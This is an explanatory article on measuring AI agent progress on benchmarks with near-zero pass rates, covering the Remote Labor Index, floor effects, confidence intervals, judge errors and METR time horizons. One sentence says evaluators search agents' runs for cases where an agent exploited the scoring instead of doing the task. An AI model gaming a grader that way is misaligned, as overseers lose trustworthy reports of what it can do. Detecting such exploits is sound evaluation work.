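# Detecting real capability gains when nearly every AI agent fails the task

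## What happens to a test when almost everyone fails it

Researchers measure what AI agents can do by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and calculating each agent's pass rate, the share of tasks it completes to the required standard. An agent is an AI model together with its harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts, time limit and budget it runs with. Pass rates separate agents well as long as each agent passes some tasks and fails others. If a benchmark is so hard that almost every agent fails almost every task, the pass rate hardly differs between a weak agent and a better one.

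### The Remote Labor Index at its launch

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) started out in that position in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it to measure how much paid remote work AI agents can do from start to finish. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe its 240 projects in *Remote Labor Index*. Most are samples of past work that freelancers on the platform Upwork sold to the researchers. Each project includes a job brief, the input files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another, which Brand and Burnham (2026) also summarize in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments. The professionals took 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of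 11.5, and the whole set cost about $144,000.

Three human judges compare each agent's deliverable with the professional's. The agent passes if a majority think a reasonable client would accept its deliverable as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

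The researchers tested six agents on 240 projects. Manus, a commercial agent product, had the highest pass rate, which RLI calls the automation rate, with six projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed five each (2.1%), GPT-5 four (1.7%), ChatGPT agent three (1.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro two (0.8%). The projects they passed also tended to be cheaper ones. Manus's six were worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all 240.

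Yet the same paper reported steady progress. Judges had also compared the agents' deliverables in pairs, and newer models generally ranked above older ones in the ratings that the researchers computed from these comparisons. Because nearly all of those deliverables were failures, the higher ratings could have meant either that newer agents were closer to doing the work or only that their failures were more presentable. Nobody could check which was true in October 2025. It is possible now because the index's best pass rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

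### The floor effect

Psychologists and educational testers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. They distinguish a test-taker's observed score from the unobservable ability it is meant to reflect. In the middle of a test's range, people with more ability score higher, but near the bottom, people of different ability get nearly the same score. For example, nearly every child in a class of ten-year-olds would get a zero on a calculus exam, including one who is two years ahead of the others in arithmetic. This bottom part of the range is called the floor, and the loss of information when scores pile up there is called a floor effect.

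Testers have several ways to spot a floor effect. Researchers who work with health questionnaires commonly report one when more than 15% of respondents get the lowest possible score. One criterion for children's intelligence tests is that a child who gets a single item right should score at least two standard deviations below the average for their age. If one right answer puts a child near the average, the test can't tell weaker children apart. On a multiple-choice exam, the floor is above zero because guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right on average.

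Under a strict reading of the 15% rule, RLI had no floor effect at launch, because no agent scored exactly zero. But all six agents scored in the lowest 2.5% of the range, with four projects separating the best from the worst. The rule is better suited to a short questionnaire with many respondents than to a test of six agents on 240 tasks.

When almost every agent fails a test, a pass/fail score hides how much the failures differ. Some of RLI's rejected deliverables were corrupt or empty files. Some were far too short, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others were web games that worked but had graphics below professional standard. All of these count as zero. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, an October 2026 study of agents that control simulated and real bodies, provides an even clearer example. One task was to find a seat and sit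 on it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the seat in seven of eight episodes, and in seven of eight it came within 20 centimeters and made a sitting movement. Anthropic's Fable never found the seat. Neither agent ever sat down, so both scored zero.

A floor hides change over time in the same way. Suppose a new agent has twice the odds of completing each project as its predecessor, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If the old agent completed half of 240 equally hard projects, the new one will complete about 160, a gain of 40. If the old agent completed only 2.5% of them, the gain would be about six. If its chance of success on each project were 0.1%, neither agent would be likely to complete any, and the score would probably not show the improvement.

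### How much a rarely passed task can tell an evaluator

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, puts numbers on this. It gives every test-taker an ability and every task a difficulty, on one common scale, and makes the chance of success depend only on the difference between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, P is one half. An agent with a 2.5% chance of success has an ability 3.66 log-odds units below the task's difficulty. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Researchers now apply the model to AI, treating language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items, as in *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026). The model is a strong simplification because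 it assumes that an agent with more ability has a better chance on every task, so it can't represent an agent that is good at audio and hopeless at floor plans.

The model also gives the item information, which measures how much an evaluator learns about ability from one attempt at a task. It depends on how steeply the chance of success, P, rises with ability (the slope) and how much a single pass/fail result varies by luck (the variance). Information is the slope squared divided by the variance. In the Rasch model, the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so the information is also P(1 − P).

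This comes to 0.25 for a task that an agent passes half the time, but only 0.024, about a tenth as much, for a task it passes 2.5% of the time. The value is lower because we learn almost nothing from a failure that was nearly certain beforehand.

The total information is the sum of the information from each task. The standard error of the estimated ability, which is its typical error from chance alone, is one divided by the square root of that total. The table applies this to 240 tasks of equal difficulty and converts the result to the Elo scale used in chess. On that scale, 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1, so one log-odds unit is about 174 points.

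| Pass rate | Passes out of 240 | Information per task | Standard error (log-odds) | Standard error (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 2 | 0.008 | 0.71 | 123 |
| 2.5% | 6 | 0.024 | 0.41 | 72 |
| 15.8% | 38 | 0.133 | 0.18 | 31 |
| 50% | 120 | 0.250 | 0.13 | 22 |

The standard error at the best agent's launch pass rate was 0.41 log-odds units, more than three times what the same number of tasks would give at a 50% pass rate. This error is as large as the estimated difference between Manus, with six passes, and GPT-5, with four. To match the precision of 240 tasks with a 50% pass rate, an evaluator would need nearly 2,500 tasks as hard as RLI's were in 2025.

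These figures somewhat understate the uncertainty, because real tasks differ in difficulty. RLI's early successes clustered in a few kinds of work, such as audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple data visualization. In an extreme case, an agent might have a 50% chance of passing each of 12 projects and no chance on the other 228. It would still average six passes, but only those 12 projects would provide any information, and the standard error would grow from 72 Elo points to 100.

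Judges' mistakes also do more damage when pass rates are near zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about tests that people take with AI help, shows that if a test-taker has some minimum chance c of passing regardless of ability, a task with pass rate P keeps only a share 1 − c/P of its information. The same formula applies when judges sometimes accept bad work. If they wrongly pass 1% of hopeless deliverables, a task with a 50% pass rate keeps 98% of its information and a task with a 2.5% pass rate keeps 60%.

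Mazeika and colleagues report that RLI's judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable passed. Agreement this high is expected when nearly every deliverable fails. Two judges who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers then audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is a better safeguard.

### Floors in late 2026

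The problem remains even though scores on RLI have risen. A benchmark is useful only while agents can still improve on it, so designers look for tasks that current agents fail, and scores on new benchmarks keep starting near zero.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's work. Six models tried 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Still, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The next month Hong (2026) tried newer models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none of the six met the standard for employees. Task selection partly explains why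 none passed. Epoch had dropped a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time.

A benchmark can also have a floor in one part and not in another. On *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a set of 48 research and development tasks in computer science, the best of 12 agents passes 58% of its runs, which is close to ideal for measuring that agent. But 16 of the tasks have no passes from any agent. That third of the benchmark doesn't separate the agents, and the results can't show which of the 16 tasks agents are closest to passing. These tasks may also not be hard in the way their designers meant. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of command-line tasks for agents, points out that a task with no passes may demand an ability that agents lack, or may be faulty. Its reviewers rejected many candidate tasks that agents had failed, for reasons such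 as ambiguous instructions or a broken automatic checker.

### What counts as a real gain

When a score near the bottom of the scale rises, an evaluator needs to know whether the gain is real, meaning that the agent has become more likely to complete tasks of this kind, to the required standard, under fixed conditions.

"Tasks of this kind" includes tasks outside the benchmark. An agent that had memorized the professionals' deliverables would pass RLI without being any better at freelance work, which is one reason the researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private. A real gain also has to raise the chance of completing the task, so a deliverable that looks better but still fails is evidence of a gain only if agents that produce such deliverables are also more likely to succeed.

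The fixed conditions are the standard of judging, the time and money allowed and, when the claim is about the model, the rest of the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that an agent must work out for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The higher-scoring run used a lower reasoning-effort setting, so extra effort does not explain the jump.

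RLI's conditions have changed too. Brand and Burnham describe a one-hour limit and little preinstalled software in the first evaluations. By the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project on a machine with more than 30 professional applications. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better working conditions. The combined gain may be the right measure of what work a client can now hand over to an AI agent, but it is a poor basis for saying how much the models improved.

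When almost every agent fails, evaluators have looked for real gains in three main ways. Some keep the pass/fail standard but run more attempts, use easier tasks, or test the steps of a long task separately. Others use graded scores, which give credit for part of a task, as Epoch's rubric does. Still others use pairwise comparisons, in which a judge says which of two attempts at the same task is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of the Rasch model, then turns many such judgements into one rating per agent.

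## What a near-zero pass rate can and cannot show

An evaluator who sees a pass rate of 2.5% should first work out which true pass rates could plausibly have produced it. An agent's true pass rate is the share of tasks it would pass if given a very large number of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from such a pool, which makes the score an estimate that needs an error bar.

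### Exact intervals and the rule of three

For small counts, a common choice of error bar is the Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval, which covers every true rate reasonably compatible with the number of passes. Manus passed six of RLI's 240 projects, which gives a 95% interval from 0.9% to 5.4%. If its true rate were at the lower end, it would have had a 2.5% chance of passing six or more projects, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of passing six or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two projects, which gives an interval from 0.1% to 3.0%.

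The calculation is simplest when an agent passes nothing. An agent with a true pass rate p fails all of n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with a zero, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is known as the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No passes in 240 tasks still allow a true rate of about 1.25%. (Statistical software often gives 1.5% instead, because it computes a two-sided interval and keeps only 2.5% for the upper end.)

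The limit is much looser on a small test. None of the models that Epoch AI tried on its 11 staff tasks met the standard for employees, but a model that fails all 11 could still have a true pass rate as high as 24%. Evaluators can also use the rule to plan a test. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which measures how often agents cause damage, uses it to show that claiming a damage rate of "less than 1%" requires a few hundred runs without any damage.

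### Why the usual error bar fails near zero

Most published error bars for language models come from a simpler formula, which Miller also recommends:

pass rate ± 1.96 × √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n)

This is a normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem. The theorem says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. When the pass rate is near zero, the distribution of the number of passes is lopsided, because the number can't fall below zero but can easily be a few higher than expected. The formula also estimates the size of the error from the same handful of passes, so if there are none, the estimated error is zero.

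| Passes out of 240 | Pass rate | Normal approximation | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.8% | −0.3% to 2.0% | 0.1% to 3.0% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 0.5% to 4.5% | 0.9% to 5.4% |
| 38 | 15.8% | 11.2% to 20.5% | 11.5% to 21.1% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests to measure how often the normal approximation's 95% intervals contain the true pass rate. With 100 tasks, the intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%. They do much worse when the true rate is near 0%, even with more tasks. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass none of 240 tasks in 30% of tests, and each time the interval would be 0% to 0%. Overall, only about 70% of the agent's 95% intervals would contain its true rate.

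Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval, another formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals, because many of the rates it reports are close to zero. For Manus, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are both 1.2% to 5.3%. Choosing among these three intervals matters much less than avoiding the normal approximation.

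All of these intervals are too narrow if the tasks are not independent. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 math problems from a benchmark that contains many variants of each problem. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, scores varied more than three times as much between draws as when every problem had its own template. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the right value only 51% of the time. The effect was much smaller for software tasks that shared a code repository. It is probably small for RLI too, since 358 freelancers supplied the initial 550 projects.

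### Comparing two agents

Manus passed three times as many projects as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but luck could easily have produced that gap. If the two agents were equally good, each of their eight passes would be about as likely to belong to one as to the other, like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur about 29% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which relies on essentially the same calculation, gives a p-value of about 0.29. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, which would have required ten passes for Manus to Gemini's two.

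The other launch results don't show a real difference between the agents either. If all six had the same true pass rate of 1.7% on equally hard projects, their scores would differ at least this much by chance about three quarters of the time. That figure would be lower if the agents had a real chance on only a few projects, but it would still be about 40% if every agent had a 50% chance on the same eight or so projects and none on the rest.

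A large p-value is not evidence that two agents are equal. The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gives a 91% probability that Manus's true rate was higher than Gemini's. That is a reason to favor Manus, but a weaker one than 91% suggests, because these two agents had the largest gap of the 15 possible pairs.

A larger benchmark could have settled the matter. The chance that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates, the number of tasks that each agent must attempt is roughly

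n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is the constant for 80% power and a 5% significance level. Telling 2.5% from 0.83% takes about 920 tasks per agent, or a little over 1,000 with Fisher's stricter test. With RLI's 240 projects, the power is only about 30%. Yet the better agent here has three times the odds of success, and if the two rates were 64% and 36%, the same ratio of odds would take only about 50 tasks to detect.

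Detecting smaller gains takes even more trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that it takes about 4,670 trials per model to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The paper is about harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for passes. Putting an upper limit on one agent's rate takes far fewer trials, since 300 failures in a row show that the rate is below about 1%.

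### Reading the July 2026 leaderboard

In July 2026, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard listed pass rates without confidence intervals. An evaluator can add them by converting the rates back into numbers of passes. The page listed 230 scored projects, but rates such as 8.33% and 6.25% correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 240, not 230. The last column uses Fisher's test to compare each agent with Manus's six passes at launch.

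| Agent | Passes out of 240 | Exact interval | p-value against Manus at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 2.0% to 7.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 3.5% to 10.1% | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 5.2% to 12.6% | 0.008 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 11.5% to 21.1% | below 0.00001 |

Opus 4.6 passed four more projects than Manus had at launch, which alone is not good evidence of a gain. The results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are good evidence, because luck can't plausibly explain them. The longer time limits and better software of 2026 may still explain part of the rise.

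Comparing agents by checking whether their intervals overlap is a mistake. In the table, the intervals for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 overlap, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two agents.

### Paired tests on shared tasks

Fisher's test treats two agents as if they had attempted different tasks. When they attempt the same ones, an evaluator can use McNemar's test, which compares them task by task. It uses only the tasks that exactly one agent passed, because a task that both passed or both failed doesn't favor either of them. If the agents are equally good, each is again equally likely to be the one that passed, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

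When nearly every agent fails, very few tasks separate any two of them. If five tasks separate two agents and all five favor the same one, the p-value is 0.0625. With six it is 0.031, which is below 0.05. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) concludes that the smallest gap the test can resolve on n tasks is 6/n. For RLI this is 2.5 percentage points, but at launch the best agent, Manus, led the worst, Gemini, by only 1.7, so the test could not have distinguished any two launch agents, whichever projects they had completed. If Manus completed both of Gemini's projects and four others, the p-value is 0.125. If they completed entirely different projects, it is 0.29. The same paper found this problem on AssistantBench, where the test needs a gap of 18.2 points and all the agents' scores span 15.2.

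Pairing is still worthwhile when a benchmark is large enough. *PolyRoute* (2026) uses an approximation in which the smallest detectable gap grows with the square root of the share of tasks on which two systems disagree. Halving the disagreement therefore halves the number of tasks an evaluator needs to detect a given gap. In the best case, where the 2.5% agent passes every task that the 0.83% agent passes, about 470 shared tasks are enough instead of more than 900. Pairing saves less if the agents are good at different kinds of work.

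### When judges record false passes

The calculations so far assume that every recorded pass is real. When real passes are rare, even a low rate of judging errors can produce more false passes than real ones. If an agent completes 1% of 1,000 tasks, and judges accept all of its good work but also 2% of its failures, they will record 10 real passes and about 20 false ones. About two thirds of the recorded passes are then false, and the measured pass rate is about 3% instead of 1%.

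In general, if p is the true pass rate, s the share of good work that judges accept and f the share of failures that they wrongly accept, then

recorded pass rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) shows that judging errors raise the score when the true rate is low and reduce it when the true rate is high. An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the equation for p, which gives (recorded pass rate − f) / (s − f). Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction.

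When the true pass rate is near zero, the correction works only if the evaluator knows f very precisely. Suppose they recheck 200 failed deliverables and find that judges had accepted four. Their estimate of f is 2%, with a standard error of one percentage point, which is as large as the true pass rate in the example. To reduce that error to a quarter of a point, they would have to recheck more than 3,000 failures. Rechecking the recorded passes would take far less work, since a test of 240 tasks would produce only about seven.

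Mazeika and colleagues could audit all of RLI's recorded passes because there were so few. To look for good work that judges had wrongly rejected, two of the researchers re-evaluated deliverables from 50 random projects. They found no such mistakes, so they put the error rate at no more than 5.8%, the exact upper limit for zero errors in 50. That limit is not very reassuring when pass rates are so low. If 5.8% of Manus's 234 rejected deliverables were wrongly rejected, that would be about 14 projects, more than twice the six it passed.

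False passes distort a trend most when judges give more of them to one agent than to another. Suppose an old and a new agent each complete 1% of tasks, but the new agent's failures look more polished, so judges wrongly accept 3% of them instead of 1%. The recorded pass rate doubles from about 2% to about 4% without a real gain. Applying the same correction to both agents doesn't solve this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on exam questions and found a case where a shared correction gave high confidence that the worse model was better.

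The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it built an AI judge for RLI. It tuned the judge to match the 3.3% pass rate that human judges had given four earlier agents. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, while the human judges gave it 6.25%. The AI judge must therefore have accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures, compared with at most about 3% of the earlier agents' failures.

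### What a score of zero establishes

If an agent passes none of 240 tasks, and the judges haven't rejected good work, its true pass rate on tasks of that kind is probably below about 1.25%. This may be all a client needs to know to decide whether to give the agent such work unsupervised.

The limit applies to the agent as tested, including its harness. GPT-5 passed four RLI projects when it worked through a command line and two when it operated a desktop computer. That difference could easily be luck, but a limit measured in one harness doesn't apply to another. The researchers reported the higher score, which introduces an upward bias. If GPT-5 had a true pass rate of 1.25% in both harnesses, it would pass three projects on average in each, but the better of its two results would average about four.

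Two agents that both score zero can differ in ability. One might have a true pass rate of 0.01% and the other 0.5%. The second is 50 times as likely to complete a task, but it would still fail all 240 tasks in almost a third of tests.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that the next score will be zero. If an evaluator starts by treating all true pass rates as equally likely, then after 240 failures there is still about a 50% chance that the same agent will pass at least one of another 240 tasks. The old result sets no limit on how well a new model or a better harness could score.

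## Measuring small chances of success with more attempts, easier tasks and separate steps

When an agent scores close to zero, an evaluator can still try to measure its small chance of success without changing what counts as a pass. The most direct way is to let the agent attempt each task many times.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of completing a task, an evaluator needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. This is the rule of three applied to repeated attempts at one task rather than attempts at different tasks.

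Repeated attempts also show how an agent's chances of success vary across tasks, which an average hides. Three agents could each average a 2.5% pass rate on 240 tasks in different ways. The first might always pass the same six tasks and fail the rest, while the second has a 2.5% chance on every task. The third might have a 9% chance on the easiest quarter of the tasks and chances of 0.9%, 0.09% and 0.009% on the other quarters. Each agent would pass about six tasks in a single round, but with more rounds they would soon differ widely in how many tasks they had passed at least once. The table gives the expected number for each agent.

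| How the 2.5% arises | 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks always passed, the rest never | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Chances from 9% down to 0.009% | 6 | 42 | 101 | 161 |
| A 2.5% chance on every task | 6 | 54 | 221 | 240 |

Real agents are usually consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. The nonprofit evaluator METR ran a GPT-5 agent several times on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

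How an agent's chances of success are spread across tasks determines how much an evaluator gains from repeating a test. Ten rounds with the agent that has a 2.5% chance on every task give 2,400 independent trials, so the standard error of its pass rate falls from 1.0 to 0.3 percentage points. Ten rounds with the agent that always completes the same six tasks produce the same result ten times. They confirm that it can do those six but provide no further evidence about how it would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

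Software researchers often report repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, the standard estimate, which *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) also gives, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no pass. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

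*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which uses the standard estimate, shows that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the measured pass rate, consistently underestimates pass@k. This happens because pass@k rises ever more slowly as the pass rate goes up, so overestimating the pass rate raises the result less than underestimating it lowers it. If one of ten attempts passes, the simpler formula puts pass@10 at 65% and the standard estimate puts it at 100%. Neither is reliable for a single task, but the errors of the standard estimate cancel out over many tasks.

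*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more tasks a model solves when it gets repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. On several kinds of tasks, the share solved at least once kept growing as attempts increased over four orders of magnitude, and each tenfold increase often added a similar amount.

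This steady growth suggests that the tasks differ widely in difficulty. The chance of failing all k attempts at a task is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. If every task had the same p, the share solved would rise sharply within about two tenfold increases in k, as in the last row of the table. It grows steadily only if the values of p are spread over several orders of magnitude, so that each tenfold increase lets the agent solve another group of tasks. This makes it risky to extrapolate from a few attempts. After ten attempts, the second and third agents in the table have passed 42 and 54 tasks, but after 100 they have passed 101 and 221.

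Pass@k rises with k even if the agent stays the same, so a higher pass@k does not by itself show a gain in ability. A client who received 250 deliverables from a freelancer would still have to find the good one. The best use of repeated attempts for measuring progress is to estimate the chance of success on a single attempt.

### Sampling until something passes

A fixed number of attempts is wasteful on easy tasks and too small on hard ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead sampled answers to each question until r had passed, a method they called PassUntil. They estimated the chance of success as r/K, where K is the number of answers sampled. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after a large number of samples, such as 100,000.

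Researchers wanted to predict how well a language model would perform before training it. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found that small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had around a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. This chance rose steadily with model size, following a formula closely enough that the researchers could predict the largest model's pass rate from the smaller models' results. The most accurate of their four predictions was for the programming test HumanEval, with a predicted rate of 5.987% and a measured rate of 5.990%. The least accurate was for a task of guessing films from emoji, with a predicted rate of 0.31% and a measured rate of 0.26%.

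The formula did not work on every task. On five of eight further tasks, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows, so forecasts from early results would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes had no passes even after 100,000 samples.

The estimate r/K is too high on average when r is small. If the true chance is 0.5% and sampling stops at the first pass, 1/K averages 2.7%, because an early lucky pass gives a very large value. Stopping at the second pass and using 1/(K − 1) instead removes this bias.

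Another approach is to extrapolate from queries on which a behavior is still rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts with each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the behavior. It then uses extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows as a deployed model receives more queries. The forecast depends on the distribution fitting the data and on the test queries representing the rare cases that matter. The method is also harder to apply to a long project than to a short answer. Hu and colleagues point out that a task usually has many correct solutions, so the probability a model assigns to one of them is not the model's chance of success.

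### Checkers and budgets

Repeated attempts give a faulty checker more chances to accept bad work. If it wrongly passes 1% of failures, independently each time, an agent that can never complete the task has a 63% chance of at least one recorded pass in 100 attempts, and a 92% chance in 250. The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on RLI accepted at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures. If its errors were independent, ten attempts would give the agent at least one false pass on about 72% of the projects it could not do.

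Code is easier to check because a computer can run it against tests, but a weak test may accept the same wrong answer every time. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles were common words, such as "it", because a model could name them by accident. METR searches its agents' runs for cases where an agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

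Many short attempts also can't replace one that is long enough. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests with budgets measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its suite of cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. On a longer exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with less than 30 million. A hundred attempts with a tenth of that budget could all fail just because the agent ran out of tokens.

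### Easier tasks of the same kind

If an agent fails every hard task, an evaluator can test it on easier ones and extrapolate. This requires a measure of difficulty that is available before any agent passes the hard tasks. METR uses the time a task takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed on half of the tasks.

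To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a curve much like the Rasch model's:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The number a reflects the agent's ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall whenever the human time doubles. The log-odds are zero at a 50% chance of success, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks and b is 1. The curve predicts a 0.7% chance of success on 32-hour tasks, which would take hundreds of attempts to measure directly. If b is 0.6, the prediction is 4.7%, about seven times as high. On two-hour tasks, the two curves predict 27% and 35%, and a small test could easily fail to distinguish them. The 50% horizon is therefore much safer to report than a tiny chance predicted for much longer tasks.

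The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

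The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, they are expert estimates rather than measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, but the best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all agents equally changes their horizons but has little effect on the trend.

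Errors that affect some models more than others do not cancel out when the models are compared. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to a task's human time, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

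METR's recent problem has been a shortage of hard tasks. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to METR's 2026 announcement. By May it was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. As agents completed more of the suite, the results became more sensitive to details of the analysis. According to a METR note from March 2026, correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older models.

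METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, so this task starts with no successes.

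### Why human time does not work for RLI

RLI seems well suited to this method because its researchers know how long the professionals took for each project. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by human time in July 2026, the pass rates were flat or rose slightly from shorter to longer projects. They would have fallen if longer projects were harder for AI agents.

This is probably because RLI covers many kinds of work. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional, but agents still can't do it well, while agents can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. A curve fitted to these results would have a b of about zero. The 50% horizon, 2^(a/b), would then be meaningless, because an agent with a 15.8% pass rate at every task length doesn't succeed half the time at any length.

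Price could also be a measure of difficulty, since the projects that agents passed at launch tended to be cheaper. But there were too few passes to fit a curve, and cheap projects may have been more common in the kinds of work agents could already do. An evaluator could look for a trend within a single category, such as audio editing, but each has far fewer than 240 projects.

### Separate steps

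A long task may have a tiny chance of success because the agent must get many steps right. If five steps must all succeed, and the agent has a 60% chance at each once it has completed those before it, its chance of completing the whole task is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 7.8%

Raising the success rate on each step to 70% more than doubles the chance of completing the whole task, to 16.8%. Pass/fail results are more informative when an evaluator tests the steps separately, because agents pass a single step more often than they complete the whole task.

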